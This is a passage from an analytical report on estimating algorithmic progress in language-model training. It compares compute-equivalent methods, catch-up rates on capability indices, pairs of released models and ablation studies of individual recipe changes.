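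*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless uses such a slope from Epoch AI's work, a rise of about 6.5 points on the public index per unit of the natural log of compute. The family average of 0.168 corresponds to only about 4.0 points, and the pooled slope to about 5.2. At 6.5 points, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to about 39 times the compute, compared with 385 times at the family average.

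### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

Release date is a crude proxy for the quality of a recipe, because developers' recipes differ within any one year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this affects the estimate in a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on language-modelling loss. That paper treats algorithmic quality as a function of the calendar year alone, which, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university laboratories all had equally good algorithms in 2025.

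In a simplified version with only the size of the training set, Whitfill writes the true relationship as

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where L is the loss, B is a constant, D is the number of training tokens, β is the return to more data, and β_year is the yearly improvement from better methods. The last term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so researchers fit the equation without it. The rate of progress they want is β_year/β.

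Leaving out ε biases the fit because ε is related to D. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, which makes the estimate of β too large and the estimated rate of progress too small. If those with better methods train on less data, the estimate of β is too small and the estimated rate of progress is too large.

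Either is plausible. A company with a strong data pipeline may well have strong algorithms too. But a company that can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a huge one.

Whitfill simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and log data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, so they show that the correlation can bias the estimate but not how large the bias is in practice.

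One clue to the real size of the bias is that controlled experiments, which hold the methods fixed, put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's estimate was about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator, Whitfill concludes as a first pass that the paper overstated progress by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so applying it to the whole estimate would shrink a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

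Anson Ho of Epoch AI has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of that paper. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The same argument applies to the composite index, with score in place of loss and k in place of β. It is a good reason to prefer slopes from single families, even though each has only a handful of points, because the developer's general skill is the same for every size. The problem can still arise within a family, however. Meta chose a different number of tokens per parameter for each size of Llama 3.1 and gave the smaller ones extra help, so recipe quality probably varied with compute there too. Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign the compute or the algorithm.

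### Compute equivalents of a reference family

Ruan and colleagues expressed models in compute equivalents in 2024, a year before Ho and colleagues did. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models before instruction training) in 21 families and reduced them to three underlying components, which together explained about 97% of the variation. Within each family with known compute and a consistent recipe, the main component rose nearly linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). They then estimated how much compute Llama 2, their chosen reference family, would have needed to match each of the other models.

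Unlike Ho and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues let every family have its own slope. They use Llama 2's line to convert every model's scores to compute, so the converted ratios within another family need not match the real ones. Comparing the two sets of ratios is a useful test of the single-slope assumption, and it uses the scores of actual models. Ruan and colleagues didn't report this comparison, but they published enough to calculate it. The table applies two of their formulas, one tuned to predict GSM8K scores when a model answers straight away and the other when it first reasons step by step.

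| Family, smallest to largest | Known ratio | Llama 2 equivalents, direct answers | Llama 2 equivalents, step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B (the reference) | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 72B | 180 | 150 | 50 |
| OPT, 125M to 66B | 530 | 9 | 1.3 |

For LLaMA, the estimated compute ratio is within a factor of two of the known ratio. For Qwen1.5, one formula gives an estimate close to the known ratio, but the other's is too low by more than a factor of three. The choice of target task alone can therefore change a compute equivalent by a factor of three.

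The step-by-step formula fails completely on the OPT models because it puts a heavy weight on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%. The smallest OPT model scored 26.0% and the largest 27.0%, so the formula shows almost no difference between them, although their training compute differed more than 500-fold. The ECI should be less affected, since it includes easier benchmarks and allows for flat stretches at the ends of each curve. But its curves level off at 0% at the low end, while multiple-choice scores level off at the guessing rate, so weak models could still look closer together than they are.

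The predictions that Ruan and colleagues did test fared much better. They fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 models above that limit. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, benchmark components predicted the stronger models' results far more accurately than training compute did. In a separate test on agent tasks, formulas fitted to weaker models closely predicted GPT-4's performance. They also registered their formulas publicly in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for GSM8K with direct answers were somewhat off.

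In all of these tests, the inputs for each new model were its scores on other benchmarks. *Sloth* (2024), a later paper on predicting benchmark results, stresses that the method needs a model that someone has already trained and evaluated. The method's success is good evidence that a few numbers can summarise many benchmarks, which is the first step of the conversion. It doesn't test the second step, from score to compute, because the forecast of one benchmark from others would be the same whatever slope related their scores to FLOP.

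## Open models that match older ones with less compute

Comparing two models with the same index score doesn't require knowing the slope of score against log compute. Such comparisons can show whether the yearly rates that people quote from the indices match the compute that developers of later models actually used, but not whether score rises in a straight line with log compute.

### Catch-up rates by score level

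*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each of 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, from 5 to 65 in steps of five. For each level, Scher listed the first model in the data to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute than all the earlier ones. Scher then fitted a straight line to these models' log compute against release date and calculated the yearly reduction in compute from the slope.

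The table covers models with "Confident" or "Likely" compute figures. Its last column comes from a leave-one-out check, in which Scher removed one model at a time, rebuilt the list and refitted the line.

| Score level | Period | Models on the line | Yearly reduction | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 7 | 16× | 9–22× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
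| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8–13× |
| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 | 9× | 8–33× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 7 | 210× | 50–320× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 17× | 14–26× |
| 35 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 26× | 21–9,500× |
| 40 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 17× | 9–17,000× |
| 45 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300–210,000× |
| 50 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 2× | – |
| 55 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 11× | – |
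| 60 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 6× | – |

Only one model reached 65, so that level has no rate.

The median of these rates is 16-fold a year. The other headline figure, about 60-fold, comes from a weighted average of their logarithms. Scher set the weights by judgement, favouring levels with many models on the line. Scher gave no weight to levels from 50 upwards, where each line joins two models released less than two months apart.

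Two of the nine levels that count towards the weighted average, 45 and 25, account for most of the gap between that average (60-fold) and the median (16-fold). Recalculating the average from Scher's figures gives 57-fold with all nine levels, about 25-fold without level 45, and 17-fold without either level. The median is therefore the better summary of the table.

The 30,000-fold annual rate at level 45 comes from extrapolating seven months of data, over which the fitted compute fell about 320-fold, to a full year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute, and Scher points out that the field did not find an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvements in that week.

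The lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 have a different problem. They all start from GPT-4, which scores 21.5, because it is the first model in the data to reach those levels. Weaker models that took less compute to train existed before it. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in November 2022 and scores 8.3, but Scher had to leave it out because it has no compute estimate. The line for level 5 therefore starts from a model that scores more than 16 points above that level, which overstates the compute needed to reach it in early 2023. This bias should make the four lines too steep, but three of them still show some of the slower rates in the table, so it can't account for the high rates further down.

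Scher concludes from the leave-one-out check that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates, because the low end of the range usually stays high. That seems right for most levels, but at level 10 removing one model nearly eliminates the progress. The high ends are less reassuring. At level 40, removing one model raises the rate from 17-fold to 17,000-fold, so a line with six models on it can depend almost entirely on one of them.

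Changing which compute estimates are included has similar effects. Using only the "Confident" estimates lowers the rate at level 10 from 70-fold to 1.2-fold, while including every estimate raises the rate at level 50 from twofold to about 3 × 10¹⁶-fold. That increase comes mainly from adding Grok 4, which was trained with a lot of compute and becomes the earliest model on the line, shortly before some models trained with much less.

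### Objections to the 60-fold figure

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the ECI method paper with Ho and colleagues, objected that two models drove Scher's results. Llama 3.1 405B is the first model on the line for level 25, and Grok 3 is the first on the line for level 45. Many people believe that Meta and xAI made up for inefficient training recipes by using a lot of compute on these models. If so, the next developer with an ordinary recipe would appear to have made a large advance. Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

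When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Scher noted that neither model affects the lines at 30, 35 and 40, where the rates are 17-fold to 26-fold. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the average fell a lot for what was effectively the loss of one data point, and so preferred the median.

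Missing models could make the measured rate too high or too low. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it used. Including it would have made the line at 45 less steep. Shah still expects the absence of proprietary models to make measured rates too low in most cases. That would follow if the leading companies have the most efficient recipes, because their later models would then extend the lines downwards.

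Shah's more basic complaint was that the method is unreliable, because its results range from about onefold to tens of thousands-fold and respond strongly to choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. But most of the results still lay above threefold, the older figure Scher had previously believed.

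Shah agrees with Scher that threefold is too low for catch-up, but considers even 16-fold to 26-fold somewhat inflated. Some of the inflation could come from developers tuning later models to the benchmarks. Some also comes from reasoning training, which lets a model score higher by using more compute when it answers. Scher first responded that reasoning is simply a better method, as the transformer architecture was. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total resources needed to reach a capability, but stops being one when users have to supply some of those resources as they run the model.

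Whether the running cost matters depends on the task. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cybersecurity exploits for about $24 each, a trivial sum for a serious attacker. Shah prefers to look at the hardest tasks that are currently worth paying for, where the running cost is large enough to matter.

Another commenter, YafahEdelman, pointed out that Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially for older models, as estimates awaiting independent evaluation, and doesn't make clear how it arrives at them. The early part of several lines could therefore be based on these estimates. Scher responded by starting the analysis in July 2024, when most models had proper test results. The median was then 17-fold and the weighted average 71-fold, so the estimated scores don't seem to be causing the fast rates.

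Prices provide a partial external check. Scher found that the price per token of reaching a given score had fallen by a median of 37-fold a year, but newer models use many more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Scher cites, accounted for the extra tokens and found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3-fold a year. These figures reflect the cost of running models rather than training them, so they don't refute a faster rate for training. Scher treats them as a small reason to lower the estimate.

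### The same method with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues had already used the fixed-score method on their own index to check their sixfold estimate. They sorted models into buckets 0.3 units wide and fitted a line only where a bucket had at least three models that each used less compute than the one before. Ten buckets qualified, with yearly compute reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold and a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method quite unreliable because so few models qualify.

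Their results depend heavily on where the bucket edges fall. The bucket from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300-fold a year, while the overlapping bucket from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10-fold. The difference comes from which models each bucket includes, not from a change in the pace of AI research.

The width of the buckets is another source of error. At their average slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. If the first model in a bucket is at the top and a later one is at the bottom, the later one could have used a sixth of the compute without any improvement in the recipe. Scher's rule is stricter about later models, which have to reach the same threshold, but it lets the first model overshoot, as GPT-4 does.

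Scher objects that Ho and colleagues give this method too little weight. Their main estimate takes its slope from only 12 Llama models, while the direct comparison uses more models and needs no slope. The criticism of the main estimate is fair, but the direct comparison also depends on few models, because its line runs only through the handful that set records for low compute, however many models are in the database.

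Ho and colleagues also made the reverse comparison. They held training compute roughly constant, within a factor of √2 either side of a reference amount, and measured how fast the best score rose. The results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

Together, the two medians imply a value for the slope, although the paper doesn't calculate one. If better recipes each year add 0.4 units at fixed compute and cut the compute needed for a fixed score tenfold, then exp(0.4/k) = 10, so k = 0.4/ln 10, or about 0.17. This is almost exactly the average slope from the Llama families. The two methods are rather different, but they use the same scores and compute figures, and each median comes from a very wide range of values. A yearly gain of 0.3 instead of 0.4 would give a slope of 0.13.

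### Four pairs of released models

Individual pairs are easier to inspect than a fitted line, because it is possible to look up what each developer did. For a yearly rate r and a gap of m months, the predicted saving in compute is

predicted ratio = r^(m/12)

The table shows the fold error in brackets for the sixfold and 60-fold rates. The predictions and fold errors are this report's own calculations from the published compute figures and release dates.

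| Older and newer model | Gap in months | Known ratio | Predicted at 6× a year | Predicted at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | 11 | 3.1 (0.28) | 13 (1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 12 | 2.1 (0.18) | 5.5 (0.46) |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 1 | about 5 | 1.2 (0.23) | 1.4 (0.28) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 62 | 37 to 4,300, inferred | 11,000 (2.6 to 300) | 1.8 billion (400,000 to 48 million) |

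**Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.** Scher chose these two Alibaba models as a sanity check. Alibaba trained the older model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 18 trillion tokens. With its 72 billion parameters and a 10% allowance for post-training, that comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly one-eleventh as much. It also scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B when it reasons before answering, so the 11-fold difference understates the saving at equal scores.

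The prediction at 60-fold a year is very close, but a close match should be expected. Scher fitted the trend to the most efficient models from a period that includes both releases, and chose these two partly because each was near the efficiency frontier when it came out.

Scher also compared the base models, before any instruction or reasoning training, and found them very close in ability on a different set of benchmarks, so reasoning doesn't explain the saving. The newer model also needed less computation to answer the questions in the Artificial Analysis tests, about a third of the older model's by a rough count. It produced about 60 million tokens, against 8.5 million for the older one, but each token took roughly a twentieth of the operations.

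Distillation is harder to dismiss, because the Qwen Team's technical report on Qwen3 describes training the smaller models, including this one, on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The largest, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Counting all of that compute toward the smaller model would shrink the reduction in compute from 11-fold to 1.6-fold. This distillation doesn't affect the comparison of base models, since it happened in post-training. However, the Qwen Team also used the older Qwen2.5 models to write and clean some of the pre-training text, so the Qwen3 base models still depended partly on earlier models.

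The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on MMLU-Pro (75.9% against 73.3%) and clearly better on GPQA's science questions (59.1% against 51.1%).

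Both rates underpredict this saving, and the sixfold rate does so badly. A 12-fold saving in five months would be nearly 400-fold at the same pace over a full year. Shah's distinction between leaders is useful here. Meta used all of its model's parameters on every token, and says it chose this design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Part of DeepSeek's advantage therefore came from a method that was known before those five months and that Meta had decided against. DeepSeek also reports distilling reasoning ability into DeepSeek-V3 from one of its R1 models, and the FLOP figure leaves out this distillation.

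The fivefold saving between Grok 4 and GPT-5 took only a month, so converting it to a yearly rate raises any error in it to the twelfth power. If the true saving were 3.3-fold, the yearly rate would fall from about 240 million-fold to about 2 million-fold.

Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published the compute used to train these models, so both figures are outside estimates. The pair illustrates a weakness in the method, but it is a poor test of any rate.

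OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in August 2025. The long gap helps because errors shrink when one takes a root to get an annual rate. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours on H100 chips for the larger gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for the 20b version. At 40% utilisation, the 20b version took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 6 × 10²³ in 8-bit. The two models therefore used roughly equal compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU.

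The models in this pair differ in score rather than compute, so the score gap has to be converted into a compute gap. Epoch AI did this using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier non-reasoning models, and estimated an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Compounded over 62 months, that is between 37-fold and 4,300-fold. Because the "known" ratio in the table is itself inferred from benchmark scores, this pair is weak evidence. The ratio also rests on one benchmark, and the newer model's score includes any gains from reasoning or undisclosed distillation.

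Even so, it is hard to reconcile with very fast rates over long periods. Scher's trend of a 60-fold fall each year starts in March 2023. If the compute needed for GPT-3's performance had fallen that fast since 2020, the same performance would have needed about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by August 2025, enough to train a billion-parameter model on some 30,000 tokens, roughly the text of a novella. If the compute needed instead fell threefold a year until March 2023 and 60-fold a year afterwards, the total reduction would be about 400,000-fold, nearly a hundred times the top of the range that Epoch AI's figures imply. With 16-fold in place of 60-fold, the total would be about 17,000-fold, or about four times the top of the range.

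The three pairs with short gaps are all well above the sixfold rate, and the one with a long gap falls short of it. Selection probably explains some of this. People write about a new model when it needs surprisingly little compute, and a model that needs more compute than its predecessor for the same score is never included in the comparison. One developer's unusually good or bad training recipe matters much less over five years.

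Followers can also improve faster than the frontier, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models had help from existing models. The recent pairs are good evidence that sixfold a year is too slow a forecast of catch-up, but much weaker evidence that 60-fold is right.

### Equal scores, unequal models

These comparisons all assume that models with the same score are equally capable. Small recent models cast some doubt on this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort both scored 42 on the version of the index in use in April 2026.

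The two models differed considerably on more specific measures. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. On a separate index of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, Qwen3.5 27B led 55 to 46. Artificial Analysis attributes the AA-Omniscience gap to size, because a model with more parameters can recall more facts and longer reasoning doesn't make up for the difference.

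Matching GPT-5's average score therefore takes less compute than matching it on every task. A developer can score well on the index by improving a model's agentic skills, even if the model falls far behind on knowledge, and the fixed-score method will attribute the whole compute saving to a better recipe. The measured saving depends on how the index weights the two. If it gave factual recall more weight, small models would score lower and appear to catch up more slowly.

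### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher's original post included a dated forecast, and Shah wrote another version of it during their exchange. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, and forecast how little compute a model would need to score 65 on the index a year later. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9, and Epoch AI put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Implied reduction in a year |
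|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | about 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

The two forecasts are much closer than a reader would expect from the rest of the exchange. Shah added that the forecast was based on Scher's data taken at face value, and that the index would probably overstate what Shah would call catch-up progress.

The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be settled, partly because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Artificial Analysis retired version 3.0 of the index in December 2025, soon after Scher collected the data. By late September 2026 it was using version 4.3, which had replaced most of the older benchmarks with harder ones. If the question is read literally, a score of 65 would then be much harder to reach, since even the best models scored only 57 in April 2026.

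A sensible reading would require a model to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on whichever version of the index was current. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* and LLMBase, which both republish Artificial Analysis data, list later scores of 32.9 and 25.4 for that model. Neither states the index version, but the scores are probably from 4.0 and 4.1 respectively. Both sites list identical results for the model on individual tests, such as 79.7% on GPQA Diamond and 13.8% on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The model had not changed, so the fall from 65.9 to 25.4 came from changes in how the index was put together.

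On that reading, low-compute models had passed the mark well before the deadline. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, scored 37 in April, according to Artificial Analysis, above the 32.9 that probably applied at the time. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, but that model is less likely to be the one that passed the mark with the least compute. If it uses all 27 billion parameters on every token, its training compute would pass Shah's central estimate after fewer than 2 trillion tokens, which is very few by current standards.

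Artificial Analysis doesn't give the smaller model's training compute, so there is no result to compare with the forecasts. By the rule of thumb, a model with 3 billion active parameters would match Scher's central estimate if trained on about 11 trillion tokens and Shah's if trained on about 17 trillion. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it had for Qwen3, the total would be about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above both central estimates but within both ranges. Exceeding the top of Shah's range would take more than 55 trillion tokens. A less well-known model could have reached the mark with less compute than any of these amounts.

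Later scores are unlikely to help. Version 5 of the index came out in October 2026 and, according to Globaia, has new scores for only the newest models. Globaia switched its chart of AI progress to Epoch AI's index for that reason. Raschka's gallery of model designs also lists models that had a score on version 4.3.2 but have none on version 5.0.

The ECI would have been a steadier measure, because Epoch AI fits old and new models together and a model roughly keeps its place on the scale when the benchmarks change. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144, which ranked tenth among the 142 models tracked at its release and now ranks 100th of 242. Artificial Analysis now has a similar measure. Its *AI Trends* describes a Progress Index that estimates general capability across the company's tests using a related statistical method. Either index could supply a fixed threshold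 for a new forecast, but developers would still have to provide the compute figures.

Even a clean result would have done little to settle the dispute over rates, because the central estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, while a "Confident" compute figure may be off by a factor of 3. Reducing 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP sixfold would give 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and reducing it 60-fold would give 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures lie within both forecasters' 80% ranges.

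## Ablations that measure each change in the recipe

DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than Llama 3.1 405B with about a twelfth of the training compute, but the models differ in architecture, data and post-training, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, give the mixture-of-experts design a compute multiplier of 7 to 11. The 11 is the ratio of these two models' GPU hours, and they warn that different chips and other improvements contributed to it. The 7 comes from a better comparison, between an earlier mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one at matched compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reviewed several other studies and put the multiplier at no more than about 2.

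### What an ablation measures

In an ablation, a researcher trains a baseline model with some amount of compute, C, and records how well it performs. The researcher then changes one part of the recipe, trains again, and finds the compute, C′, at which the changed version first performs equally well:

compute multiplier = C / C′

Sanderson and colleagues, for example, trained a small GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps. When they changed only how the model encodes word order, it reached the first run's final loss after about 26,700 steps. Each step uses the same amount of compute in both runs, so the multiplier is 50,000/26,700, or 1.87.

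Ablations avoid the selection bias that Whitfill described in comparisons of released models, because the researcher sets both the method and the compute. They also address confounding, which *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes for training data. If a model trained on one dataset beats a model trained on another, the reason may be a better dataset, a better architecture, a better learning rate or more compute.

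An ablation can still mislead if one version gets better settings than the other. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, when they trained it with the older optimiser SGD and a batch size over 128. Other researchers have found settings that nearly close the gap between SGD and its successor, Adam. A poorly tuned old method looks worse than it is, which inflates the multiplier of its replacement.

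### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute each one needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. Such a run takes roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and training Llama 3.1 405B took tens of billions of times as much.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
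|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding (how the model tracks word order) | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each attention step (rescaling the signals) | RMSNorm after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm before each attention step | LayerNorm before it | 1.09 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD | 1.67 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

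No single change doubles efficiency. Several of the changes are standard in current models. RMSNorm and the learning-rate schedule matter more than the table shows because they also make training more stable, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

Sanderson and colleagues worked with somewhat larger models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added improvements to an old baseline. They didn't calculate the last row of the next table, which is the product of the three separate multipliers.

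| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |

FlashAttention is a useful control here. It reorganises how a chip moves data around during the attention calculation and leaves the result of the calculation alone, so its true multiplier in FLOP should be 1. The measured 1.06 therefore gives a rough idea of the noise in these experiments. (FlashAttention does save time. It cut the larger model's training run from 484 minutes to 320.)

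Rotary encoding has a multiplier of 1.44 in one paper and 1.87 or 1.35 in the other, depending on the model's size. Gundlach and colleagues expect the multiplier to depend on context length, which was only 128 tokens in their runs. Applying a multiplier measured in one setup to another introduces an error of perhaps 30% or 40%, even for a simple and well-studied change.

Sanderson and colleagues report inconsistent figures for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. They give a multiplier of 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger, and interpret the rise as a sign that the benefits of sparse attention come with scale. But the larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. By their definition, a version that gets below the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps must have a multiplier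 of at least 1, so either the loss or the 0.96 multiplier is wrong.

### The whole is less than the product of its parts

Multiplying the compute savings from individual changes can overstate what the changes save together. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building what they call a Retro Transformer, which returns the activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule to older choices. They found the modern version 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

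They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before Transformers. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes gives 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9.

These two shortfalls have the same source, because almost all of the disagreement comes from the four later changes. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 leaves 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves 5.9, so the two estimates nearly agree on that step.

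The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs, which seem closer to how they measured the separate components, give 2.7 and 5.9. By these figures, the four changes together achieve about three-quarters of their product, and multiplying the components for the whole step from the LSTM gives about 7.8, against a measured 5.9. The product is still too large, but by a third rather than by a factor of nearly three.

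Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might run far worse in an otherwise modern car than in the original Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. Anyone who judged modern engines by that test would overrate them, along with every other part tested the same way.

The analogy applies to experiments that remove parts from a modern model. Experiments that add parts to an old one can err in the opposite direction. If two techniques work only in combination, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so multiplying their measured effects counts that benefit twice, while adding either one alone achieves nothing. If two techniques solve the same problem, either one looks valuable when added alone but harmless when removed. Gundlach and colleagues removed parts and Sanderson and colleagues added them, so their multipliers aren't quite the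 same quantity.

Sanderson and colleagues' three additions look close to independent. Their measured combined effect is 5% or 6% below the product of their separate effects at both sizes, about the same as the error on FlashAttention. These numbers don't support the researchers' suggestion that the additions help one another.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimate the total gain they can account for at small scale. They multiply the 7.9 by other papers' estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, and get about 76. This is probably an overestimate, because they multiply the borrowed estimates at full value after showing that gains combine to less than their product. The 2024 paper on language-modelling loss, the source of the threefold yearly rate, implies a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which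 is 290 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to improvements that save more compute at larger scales.

They ran no ablations on data, however, and their factor of 3 for datasets is a guess from other people's work.

### Holding the recipe fixed and changing the data

Changes to the training data are harder to test than changes to the architecture, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. A model predicts text best when it resembles its training data, so these models have to be compared on the same benchmarks instead.

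Li and colleagues built a public testbed for this in 2024. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the architecture and training settings at each of five scales, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, so that only the dataset varied. They ran 416 baseline experiments and scored each model on 53 tasks. Their Core score is an average over 22 of these tasks, which give a steady signal even in small models. A Core score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

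Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known public datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on Core. Li and colleagues' own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, did much better. They made it by training a simple classifier to recognise helpful, explanatory writing and keeping only the 10% of web pages it scored highest. The table compares DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, in models of the same size.

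| Dataset | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

DCLM-Baseline beats FineWeb-Edu on both MMLU and Core with half the compute, so its multiplier is at least 2. Li and colleagues don't give a figure for this pair, but the gains from doubling the tokens suggest about 2 on MMLU and between 2 and 3 on Core. Gundlach and colleagues read the wider results as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another, with a claimed gain of about 10 for DCLM-Baseline.

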